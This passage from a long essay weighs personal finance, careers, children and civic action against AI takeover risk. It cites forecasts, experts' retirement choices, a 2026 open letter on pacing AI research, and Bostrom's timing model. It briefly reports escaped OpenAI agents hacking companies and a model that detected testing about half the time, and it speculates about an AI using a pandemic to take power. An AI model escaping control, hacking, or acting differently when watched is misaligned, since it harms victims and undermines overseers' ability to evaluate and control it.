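Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take an AI few resources mostly supports the first row. If he is right, that is good news for humanity, but an individual could do little beyond staying alive until the AI is in control.

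Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks an AI takeover would probably kill either almost no one or almost everyone. He compares it to airliner crashes, most of which kill either nobody or everyone on board. He expects people to fight back if an AI's industry threatens to kill them, and either defeat it early or provoke it into exterminating them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also protect people well until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly.

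Overall, Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average, which is consistent with a 37% chance of takeover if about half of people die in the 8% scenario.

The crash comparison is weak, since nobody knows how the powers and aims of future AIs will be distributed. Diseases also don't fit the pattern. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and an AI that used a pandemic to take power might stop once resistance collapsed. Levin's point about people fighting back is better, because it undermines scenarios in which billions passively die while the rest live on undisturbed.

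Greenblatt and Levin agree that their disagreement shouldn't change what most people do, but it affects how much private precautions could help. On Greenblatt's original figures, 75% of takeovers leave survivors, and about 35% of people die in those takeovers, so perfect precautions could raise a person's chance of surviving a takeover by at most 26 percentage points. On Levin's figures, the limit is about 11 points if half the people in his middle group die.

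| | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain, given a takeover | 26 points | 11 points |
| Largest possible gain, if a takeover is 10% likely | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Gain if precautions prevent one in 20 of these deaths | 1,300 micromorts | 540 micromorts |

The one-in-20 figure is an illustration and could easily be far too high. Even so, 40 hours of preparation need to remove only 92 micromorts to be worthwhile, so ordinary disaster supplies could be worthwhile on either set of figures. The worked example already includes takeovers with many survivors among its survivable disasters, so adding these gains to its total would count them twice.

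## Money, work, family and where to live when the date is unknown

An AI that never attacked anyone could still leave most people without an income by doing their jobs for less than they need to live on. Losing an income can shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. These men died at 1.5 to 2 times the expected rate in the following year, and their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. A 30-year-old American man has an annual risk of about 2,100 micromorts, so a similar first-year rise would add 1,050 to 2,100 micromorts, well above the risk from a year of average motorcycling. The men in Pennsylvania lost their jobs while most people around them kept theirs, so widespread job losses could have a milder or worse effect.

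If an AI could do a job for $2 an hour, few employers would pay a person $20. People who lost their wages for good would have to live on what they own, on relatives or on the state, unless they found work that customers want a human to do. Someone who spends $30,000 a year and has $60,000 saved could last two years. If AI halved all their expenses, they could last four, but rent might not fall, because AI can't make more land in places where people want to live.

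### What Todd advised, and what he has changed

In his 2024 advice, Todd expected wages to collapse and recommended large savings to get through it. He also thought long-term fixed-rate debt could pay off, because investments might grow much faster than the interest in an AI-driven boom. He advised getting to know well-informed people, who can help with decisions when events move quickly. He recommended becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AGI (the United States or a close ally). Anything that takes years, such as immigration or promotion, should in his view be done before the intelligence explosion. He chose steps that would be useful even if AGI were a long way off.

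In his 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Todd again discussed saving more and citizenship. He also discussed land, and skills that are either close to AI or far from it.

By May 2026 Todd had become more hopeful about wages, at least for the next few years. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, that automating part of a job often raises its pay. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and in the United States they now earn around $500,000 a year. Todd also said that cash machines halved the staff needed in each bank branch, which made branches cheaper to open. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years, until people began to bank on their phones.

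In one economic model he cited, from the research group Epoch AI, wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash years later, once companies have put the technology to use everywhere. If 1% of tasks always needed a person, wages in the model could keep rising indefinitely. The outcome therefore depends on whether automation stops at 99% of tasks or reaches 100%, which nobody can forecast.

Todd therefore doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber. The pay gap is large and could take years to close. For example, if a consultant's pay of $100,000 fell by 5% a year and a plumber's pay of $63,000 rose by 3%, the plumber would earn less for nearly six years. Todd suggests looking for the parts of office work that are hardest for AI, such as managing people and making decisions in messy situations. Someone undecided between college and a trade has more reason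 than before to choose the trade, though robots may eventually do that work too.

### Whether capital will matter more after AGI

The blogger L Rudolf L gives the best-known argument that owning things will matter more than ever:

1. Money is bad at buying exceptional work today, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often uninterested in money. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, was better funded than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind.
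2. Anyone who can pay for the computers can copy an AI worker, so money will buy exceptional work easily.
3. Most people's power comes from their labour. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a practical reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.
4. Once AI does that work, people without capital lose their bargaining power, and those who already have capital keep their lead permanently.

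L Rudolf L is mainly worried about a frozen society whose rulers no longer need anyone else. He doesn't predict mass hunger. He thinks governments could pay everyone a basic income out of the new wealth, and that even a few generous billionaires might end poverty if the economy grew enough. He has said that many readers mistook his argument for advice to save.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains why a lead in wealth might be permanent. If everyone had equally good AI investment advice, everyone would earn the same return. If one person starts with $100,000 and another with $100 billion, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, the first person ends up with $100 million. That would make anyone comfortable at today's prices, but the second person is still a million times richer.

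One reply is that ownership depends on law. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if people control AGI but nobody needs human labour, politics and law alone would set everyone's income. A government that could withhold a basic income could also tax or confiscate shares. L Rudolf L answers that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. That history is a reason to doubt that governments will make everyone equal, but it is weaker evidence that they will let people starve, since many unequal countries already pay pensions.

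Levin replies to people who hope their savings will buy them a share of the distant future. He argues that this would work only if power were concentrated enough to shut out billions of people, but not so concentrated that the very richest could take small investors' property. He thinks that balance is unlikely, and doubts that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 would make any measurable difference.

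L Rudolf L's argument is more useful for the years just after wages fall, when a government may not yet have decided what to pay people. Savings worth two or three years of living costs could be enough to keep a home during that time, even if they bought no influence.

### Spend it now or invest it

Levin tells people in their thirties or younger that they will usually be better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. By then, a family that postponed a trip to Italy may be dead, or so rich that the money it saved hardly matters.

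A commenter answered that $1,000 invested today might become $1,000,000 by 2040, when there will also be better things to buy. That would take 64% annual growth for 14 years. At a more ordinary 7%, the $1,000 would become about $2,600. Levin replied that most people can't expect a thousandfold return once they allow for catastrophe and policies that redistribute wealth. He also expects time, not money, to limit what people can enjoy in a world of abundance.

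How much savings have to grow to be worth keeping depends on how rich their owner will be. If the owner is ten times richer by 2050, and an extra dollar is then worth a tenth as much to them, a dollar saved now has to grow tenfold to be worth as much as a dollar spent now. That takes about 10% a year. If there is also a 50% chance that the owner will be dead or money will no longer work, the dollar has to grow twentyfold, or 13% a year. But if the owner has lost their wages and has no other income, a saved dollar could be worth more to them in 2050 than today, even if it hasn't grown.

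Levin's advice therefore suits a future in which everyone becomes rich, and his critic's suits one in which becoming rich depends on owning property. They disagree about money that someone in their thirties would otherwise lock away for retirement, not about emergency savings, which Levin also recommends.

### Saving X% of the normal amount

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a compromise in which you estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, and save X% of what you would otherwise save.

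For example, a 40-year-old might normally save $10,000 a year and retire at 67, in 2053. Interpolating between the dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast gives about a 44% chance that AGI arrives before 2053. That leaves a 56% chance that it doesn't, so X is 56 and the person saves $5,600 a year. Levin thinks AGI is more than 80% likely before 2037, so on his forecast they would save less than $2,000 a year.

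If the person follows the rule and AI does not arrive, they retire with only 56% of the money they need, or 20% on Levin's forecast. How bad that is depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a comfortable one. A standard economic model divides life into work and retirement and gives the best share of income to save, s, as:

s / (1 − s) = k × X^(1/γ)

Here X is written as a fraction, and k is set so that someone certain to need the savings puts away 15% of their income. γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. A dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if γ is 1, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

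| Chance of an ordinary retirement | The X% rule | Best saving if γ = 1 | Best saving if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | $5,600 | $6,000 | $8,500 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,300 | $6,200 |

The rule is close to the best choice for someone with a γ of 1. But a person who strongly wants to avoid being poor in old age should save more than half the normal amount, even if they think AI is 80% likely to make saving unnecessary. Based on initial calculations, the post's author also suspected that people should save somewhat more than the rule implies.

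The rule treats savings as worthless after transformative AI, which is correct if everyone is rich or dead. But if wages collapse and the state pays little, savings become more valuable. If this happens in a quarter of the futures in which AGI arrives before 2053, the chance of needing the money rises from 56% to 67%, and the rule gives $6,700. Investments might also grow quickly in those futures, so a smaller sum could be enough.

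Employers' contributions are another exception. If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, an American has $1.80 before income tax for each dollar they put in, even after paying a 10% penalty for withdrawing the money early.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more because of AI. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, he fears that superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs, and has put some of his money into companies that might benefit, including the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. About half of his investments remain in broad global funds. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on the shares but have many more working years to earn it back.

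Buying shares in AI companies is sensible for a worker because they may rise if AI takes his job. A worker earning $50,000 might invest $20,000. If the shares rise tenfold as the job goes, they are worth four years' pay. If they lose 80% of their value and he keeps the job, he loses about four months' pay. But a technology can succeed without rewarding its early investors. The internet became as important as optimists predicted in 2000, yet shares in Cisco, which made much of its equipment, did not return to their 2000 peak until 2025.

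### Mowshowitz's case for a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) is written for people who, like him, think AI may kill everyone. But he advises them to keep living much as they otherwise would, because a normal future might still happen. Someone who hasn't planned for one will worry about it long before it arrives. They will also find it harder to get along with colleagues and family, and to admit they were wrong after giving up so much.

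He mainly argues that people can't exchange a good future for a much better present. He thinks borrowing and spending are fun for a week or a month but feel empty after a year, and that even very short forecasts leave enough time for the bills to arrive. But he does suggest doing the most important things on a bucket list earlier.

Mowshowitz applies this to debt. If someone borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it, they have to start preparing now, so they gain little. If they don't intend to repay, they need to be very confident about the date. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, there is a more than 80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2033, and its arrival wouldn't necessarily cancel the debt. He makes an exception for mortgages because they offer ordinary people a long loan on good terms, though a house ties up money and makes it harder to move. This is fairly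 close to Todd's position, since for most people Todd's fixed-rate debt would be a mortgage. Both approaches carry the risk that borrowers lose their wages before the boom has made them any richer.

Mowshowitz argues that Americans can withdraw retirement savings early in an emergency for a 10% penalty plus income tax, and that the tax advantages outweigh the penalty before many years have passed. The second claim is too optimistic for shares. Suppose a worker taxed at 22% puts $1,000 of untaxed salary into a retirement account that grows by 7% a year. If they withdraw it early after ten years, at the same tax rate, they keep $1,338. Had they paid the income tax first and held the same shares in an ordinary account, they would have $1,421 after a 15% tax on the gains. The retirement account would take about 28 years to catch up. But if they withdraw the money after losing their job, their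 tax rates will probably be lower. At 12% on income and zero on gains, they would keep $1,534 from either account. Keeping the option of a normal retirement therefore costs little, even for someone who ends up needing the money sooner.

He discourages readers from investing in AI companies that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up AI. He makes an exception for most of the largest technology companies, which have all the cash they need. His 2023 advice to favour learning to code over learning other things has aged less well. By 2026, Todd described AI as very good at software tasks that take several hours. Todd adds that engineers who review the AI's code are busier than ever, so the advice wasn't necessarily wrong, but few people in 2023 could have predicted that reviewing code would be the part of the job that remained.

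Mowshowitz now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at roughly 70%, with much of the risk in the next 2 to 20 years, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*. He still plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind.

The case for a normal life is weakest for commitments whose benefits come only at the end. An American who starts college in 2027 and wants to be a doctor needs at least 11 years of study and training, so they would finish in 2038 at the earliest. The chance that AGI arrives before they finish is more than 80% on Levin's forecast and about 20% on the Forecasting Research Institute's. Someone who shares Levin's view has good reason to prefer a shorter course, or one they would enjoy even if it never led to a career. Three years of retirement saving is a much smaller sacrifice, and the saver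 still has the money if AGI arrives in 2030.

### Children

Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should have them, except perhaps a handful whose work on AI safety is especially important. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and expects a child would too. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise similarly reasons that even 5 or 10 years would be worthwhile for children, since most seem to enjoy life from about the age of one. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. She says this assumes the worst outcome is death, and that she hasn't worked out what to think if it could be some kind of torture.

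David Krueger, who runs the AI safety organisation Evitable, decided not to have children, according to Dagens PS. When Steven Adler left OpenAI, he told followers he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family (Fortune, 2025).

Levin doesn't discourage parenthood but advises against rushing into it. He predicts that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make having a child in one's forties about as routine as it is for women in their thirties today. In American clinics, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, IVF with a woman's own eggs leads to a birth in about half of attempts begun before the age of 35, but in fewer than one in twenty begun after 42. A 33-year-old who waits ten years for better medicine could be left with those lower odds if it arrives late. Freezing eggs early improves her chances but doesn't guarantee a child. Levin's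 prediction is a fair reason to take time choosing a partner, but a poor reason for a couple who already want a child to wait.

Parents also have to decide what to prepare a child for. Wise compares the problem to training a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were coming but hadn't yet replaced the trade. Her children go to an ordinary school, partly because the pandemic persuaded her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She allows them more fun and term-time travel than she otherwise might, which will have meant a few missed lessons if the world turns out to be normal.

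### Citizenship and place

If AI produces most of the world's income, a government can share out only the part it can tax or own. L Rudolf L expects that paying a basic income to foreigners will be politically difficult, so a person's passport could matter more than their skills. This is the reasoning behind Todd's advice on citizenship, but the country with the AI companies might not be the most generous one. Norway has no leading AI company, yet its oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is worth roughly $350,000 per resident. A citizen of a country like that could benefit from American AI without living in America.

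A permanent resident of the United States usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, so someone who became one in early 2027 could apply in 2032. Levin thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive before then. Starting early is worthwhile for someone who already wants to live there, since they also gain the right to work. It makes less sense to leave a good job and elderly parents purely for a payment that no government has promised. Citizens of the leading country might also be the first targets in a war over AI.

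Todd also suggests having somewhere safe to live outside the cities. That is hard to combine with his advice to know well-informed people and advance in a career, because both are usually easier in a city. A standing invitation from a friend in the countryside gives much of the same protection, takes only a few visits to maintain, and avoids the extra driving that comes with a remote house.

### People who acted on a date

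Mowshowitz repeats a well-known story that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their pensions because they expected to die first. He gives no source. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked there, tells a narrower version in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, declined to join RAND's generous pension plan in their late twenties because they didn't think they would live to collect it. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92. He may still have been right about the danger, since the world came close to nuclear war in 1962, but he was going to need the pension if he lived to old age.

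Followers of religious predictions have lost more. The American broadcaster Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn people. Shortly before the date, Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later. *The Economics of Faith* (2016) reports that nearly all the followers chose the $5, even when the later sum was $500. The study covered only a couple of dozen people, but it shows that people who are confident of a date can place almost no value on money they would receive after it.

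Some people worried about AI have already acted on a belief that doom was imminent. Mowshowitz describes an acquaintance who did so and later admitted that it made little sense, and he cites a report of dozens of similar cases. He thinks these people mostly picked up their confidence from one another.

In 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their fears had affected their finances. The table combines the accounts in Mint and Dagens PS.

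| Expert | Estimated danger from AI | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can for retirement |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped contributing about a decade ago |
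| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years, without precautions | Has changed nothing |

Six people are too few to represent a profession, but the table shows that a high estimate of the danger doesn't determine whether someone saves. Yampolskiy reasons that if he survives, he would rather not be poor. His estimate also covers a century, and he will reach retirement age long before it ends.

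Soares has acted on his belief the longest. In October 2026 he told an interviewer that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Someone who had invested $10,000 a year for those ten years at 10% a year, less than American shares returned, would now have about $159,000. Anyone who stopped saving in 2016 because they expected the world to end by 2026 would therefore have made an expensive mistake, though Soares may have had better uses for the money, and the years he is worried about are still to come.

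Elon Musk also tells people not to worry about saving for retirement, but for the opposite reason. He expects AI to create such abundance that savings won't matter. According to Dagens PS, Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton School, replied that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share.

It is too early to tell whether other families have chosen well. In 2023, Anton and Sharon Korinek told Marketplace, for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, that they weren't saving for college for their children, aged 8 and 6. The older child will be 18 in about 2033. If college still matters then, the family could borrow or the children could choose a cheaper college, so the mistake would be costly but not ruinous. Everyone Marketplace interviewed accepted that they might be wrong.

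### Choosing without knowing the date

A person who is tempted to act on an early date can compare what they would gain if they are right with what they would lose if they are wrong. Let p be the chance that AI arrives in time to justify the choice, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it doesn't. The choice is worthwhile if:

p > L / (G + L)

If giving up retirement saving would hurt three times as much in a normal future as the extra spending would help in a short one, it makes sense only if p, the probability of a short future, is above 75%. Someone who resigns to travel the world might face a similar threshold. If their employer would give them six months' unpaid leave instead, the loss might be only half the gain, and the threshold would fall to about 33% without any change in the forecast. Making a choice easier to undo is often a better use of effort than trying to improve the forecast,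 because it lets a person act while still unsure of the date.

A choice that is hard to undo, such as selling a family home, can usually wait if a year's delay would do little harm, since a year of AI progress will reveal something about when superhuman AI will arrive. Applying for citizenship, building an emergency fund and visiting elderly relatives are useful in most futures and don't get easier with time, so there is little reason to wait for better forecasts. For long projects, it helps to ask what a person would have if AI interrupted them halfway. Two years of a nursing degree may leave someone with debt and no qualification, while two years in a paid apprenticeship leave them with wages and some skill.

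Plans also need to change when a forecast date passes without AGI, even if there is no other news. Suppose a 57-year-old plans to retire in 2037 and thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving before 2037. Their chance of an ordinary retirement is 20% today. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that chance rises to 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%, and under the X% rule, their saving would double.

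Revising the plan every year doesn't fully solve the problem. If this person recalculates X each January from 2027, spreading the chances evenly within each period, and AGI never comes, they will have saved about $47,000 by 2037 instead of $100,000, before any interest. Most of the missing money would have been saved in the early years, when they were most confident. A cautious saver can avoid this by saving nearly the normal amount until something specific happens, such as their employer replacing half of their department with AI, or a government passing a law that guarantees an income. Writing the event down in advance makes it harder to change it later to match what their friends have started to believe.

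## Working to lower the risk for everyone

One reader voted against the *Singularity Survival Guide* because it was all about personal safety. In the comments, the reader argued that if the singularity is near, the largest risks are communal, and looking after oneself does nothing to reduce them. The author answered that the precautions were quick and cheap, harmed nobody, and would leave more sensible people alive to help society through a rough period. The reader then partly withdrew the objection, saying that the advice was wise but that the post shouldn't have called personal survival "a top priority".

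Private preparation can serve as a backstop if collective efforts fail, as other people argue, but only in disasters that leave survivors. Stored water is useful then, whatever governments did beforehand. Extinction accounted for 10 of the 15.1 percentage points of risk in the earlier worked example, and the only way to lower that part is to make extinction less likely for everybody.

### Who gains from a donation

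Suppose, for illustration, that $1,000 of supplies raises the buyer's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, and that the same amount given to an organisation working on AI risk lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion.

| Use of $1,000 | Gain to the person who pays | Expected lives saved, of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 10 micromorts | 0.00001 |
| Gift | 0.000001 micromorts | 0.0082 |

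The supplies are ten million times better for the person who pays, but the gift saves about 800 times as many lives. A buyer would prefer the supplies only if they valued their own life more than the lives of about 800 strangers.

Nobody has measured how much a gift lowers the risk. At one in a trillion per $1,000, a billion dollars would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, an estimate some people would find far too low and others far too high. If the true effect is a thousand times larger, the gift saves eight lives, but the giver still gains only a ten-thousandth of what the supplies would provide. If it is about a thousand times smaller, the supplies save slightly more lives than the gift. The gift could also do harm if the money speeds up dangerous research.

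Donations to lower the risk create a free-rider problem. If 100 million people each gave $1,000 and the effects simply added up, extinction would become 1 in 10,000 less likely. Each giver would avoid 100 micromorts, ten times as many as by buying supplies, and so would the other 8.1 billion people, who paid nothing. But any one giver could buy supplies instead and lose almost none of the protection. If all the givers did that, each would avoid only 10 micromorts. Governments usually deal with such problems through taxes or rules that apply to everyone, which is a reason to work on laws as well as donate.

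### People with unusual influence

The ranking changes for someone whose decisions noticeably affect the outcome. These figures are also invented:

| Person | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Own gain | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor of $1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 micromorts | 0.0082 |
| Specialist, over a career | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 micromorts | 820 |
| Official or executive, in one decision | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 micromorts | 8.2 million |

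The executive gains as much from making that decision well as from a hundred purchases of supplies, so even a selfish executive should attend to the shared risk. By contrast, at the earlier break-even rate of 2.3 micromorts an hour, a specialist who works 2,000 hours in a year would have to remove 4,600 micromorts to gain back the time in extra life. Very few people could lower the chance of extinction by that much, almost half a percentage point, in a year. But most specialists have to work anyway, so they give up nothing by taking a job on AI risk if it pays as well as the alternative and is as enjoyable.

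People with influence can also raise the risk. Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly so that its safety practices will spread to rivals, a strategy it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers those practices "woefully inadequate". Someone who joins such a company to make it safer may do more to speed up its AI development than to reduce the risk. The executive in the table could as easily raise the risk by 1 in 1,000 as lower it.

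### What ordinary people and specialists can do

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd suggested three things people can do without changing jobs: donate, correct misconceptions about AI, and help build political support for a pause. He gave METR as an example of a good place to donate. It has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so a donation helps only if METR can find people to hire with the money.

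Some experimental evidence suggests that contacting legislators works, though it isn't about AI. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan studied a campaign in which supporters of a workplace smoking ban emailed a randomly chosen group of New Hampshire legislators. The emails raised support for the ban by roughly 20 percentage points. Bergan and Richard Cole later found an effect of about 12 points when constituents phoned Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. A call to Congress about AI takes only ten minutes, but it probably achieves less, because state legislators hear from few people and neither bill threatened some of the richest companies in the world.

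Persuading more people to worry may be less useful than giving worried people something specific to ask for. Two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Their concern seems to have reached politicians. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that public concern and the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

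Todd tells people willing to change careers that AI safety organisations need more than technical researchers. In surveys, these organisations say they are short of people to manage staff, run offices, keep accounts, handle the press and work on policy. He thinks someone with experience in another field can often move into such a role within months. He also recommends work on defences against pandemics, which would save lives even if AI stalled. The surveys don't measure how much an extra employee lowers the risk. An accountant adds almost nothing by taking a job that an equally good accountant would otherwise have filled, but may add a lot by filling a post that had been empty for a year.

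Todd also mentions a selfish benefit, which is that he feels less stressed when he is doing his part. This may be the largest personal benefit most people get from this work, and unlike the reduction in extinction risk, it goes only to those who contribute.

### Staff at AI companies and the July 2026 letter

AI companies depend on a few thousand people whom they would struggle to replace, which gives those people some power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. Both cases show that staff can change a company's decision, although the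 OpenAI staff were trying to restore a chief executive rather than reduce a risk.

Staff protests often involve several companies because a rival can accept work that one company refuses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees asked their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

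The largest such effort concerns the speed of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI research at all the leading companies together, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

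The website listed 1,171 signatures the next day. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed, and Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 in early August. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even people with this unusual influence asked the government for help, because each company is afraid to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

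It helped that the letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its escaped agents had hacked at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). After that disclosure, Altman said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In its response to the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI accepted that the world may need to pace AI at some point and offered to help develop the tools.

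Since then the companies have held back for weeks at a time. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run to tighten security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers found that about half the time Astra detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks, and called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

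According to The Business Times, Amodei also asked Congress to:

- require companies to assess the risks of their models
- place outside evaluators inside the companies
- let the government halt the development of a model that is too powerful to contain easily
- make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones

Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four months after the letter, the heads of two leading companies were still asking for the power to slow everyone down, which nobody had. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed even to this, because the hacking incident and the elections pushed in the same direction.

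Signing was still probably a good use of time. If the letter lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, which is only a guess, the average signature saved about 620 expected lives. It also cut the signer's own risk of death by 0.08 micromorts, which is worth about two minutes of life, roughly the time it takes to sign. Amodei's signature presumably had more effect than the thousandth engineer's, with the average somewhere in between.

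Countries face a similar problem to companies, but it may be easier to solve than the donor's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between safety and racing. A state that can substantially change the risk also bears a large share of the consequences, so holding back is in its own interest if catastrophe is likely enough and worse than losing the race. If that is true of both states, neither has to be generous to hold back. An agreement still might not last. In the main case of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), computing power keeps growing during a pause, and the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years of compliance. The pause can be sustained until about month 19, or month 25 with matched safety research.

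### Why people disagree about speed

A slowdown isn't in everyone's interest. Delay may make superintelligence safer, but some people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it will die waiting. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose when to have a dangerous operation that might cure them.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If success gives people 1,400 more years of life and they would otherwise have 40, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gives them only 60 more years, the limit is about 33%.

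A second model lets people wait. It makes three assumptions:

- Before the launch, everyone has the same constant yearly death rate, m₀. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5%.
- After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work cuts that probability by a fixed share, g, every year.

With r = −ln(1 − g), the waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is:

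t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Bostrom gives these results, among others:

| Risk removed each year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

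Waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work gives people little reason to wait and very fast work is soon finished. Caring less about distant years also favours waiting, because it reduces the value of distant benefits but not the danger of dying soon. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

### A young and an old person

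Whether someone should want the launch delayed for safety work depends partly on their age. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, so waiting a year lowers it to 18%. A 30-year-old man has a 0.21% chance of dying in that year, so waiting raises his chance of being alive after the launch from 80% to 0.9979 × 0.82 = 81.8%. An 80-year-old man has a 5.6% chance of dying in that year, so waiting lowers his chance from 80% to 0.944 × 0.82 = 77.4%.

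Bostrom's formula can give each of them a preferred date if m₀ changes from 1/40 to 1/50 for a 30-year-old with 50 years left, and to 1/9 for an 80-year-old with nine. But the formula assumes a constant risk of death, which greatly overstates the near-term risk for young people. It gives the 30-year-old an 18% chance of dying within ten years, when the true figure is 1.6%. The table therefore also shows the best waiting time using 2024 death rates, with men and women averaged together and the other assumptions unchanged.

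| Risk today | Age 30, formula | Age 30, real death rates | Age 80, formula | Age 80, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Now | About 15 years | Now | Now |
| 20% | 2.5 years | About 19 years | Now | Now |
| 50% | 11 years | About 24 years | Now | About 3 years |

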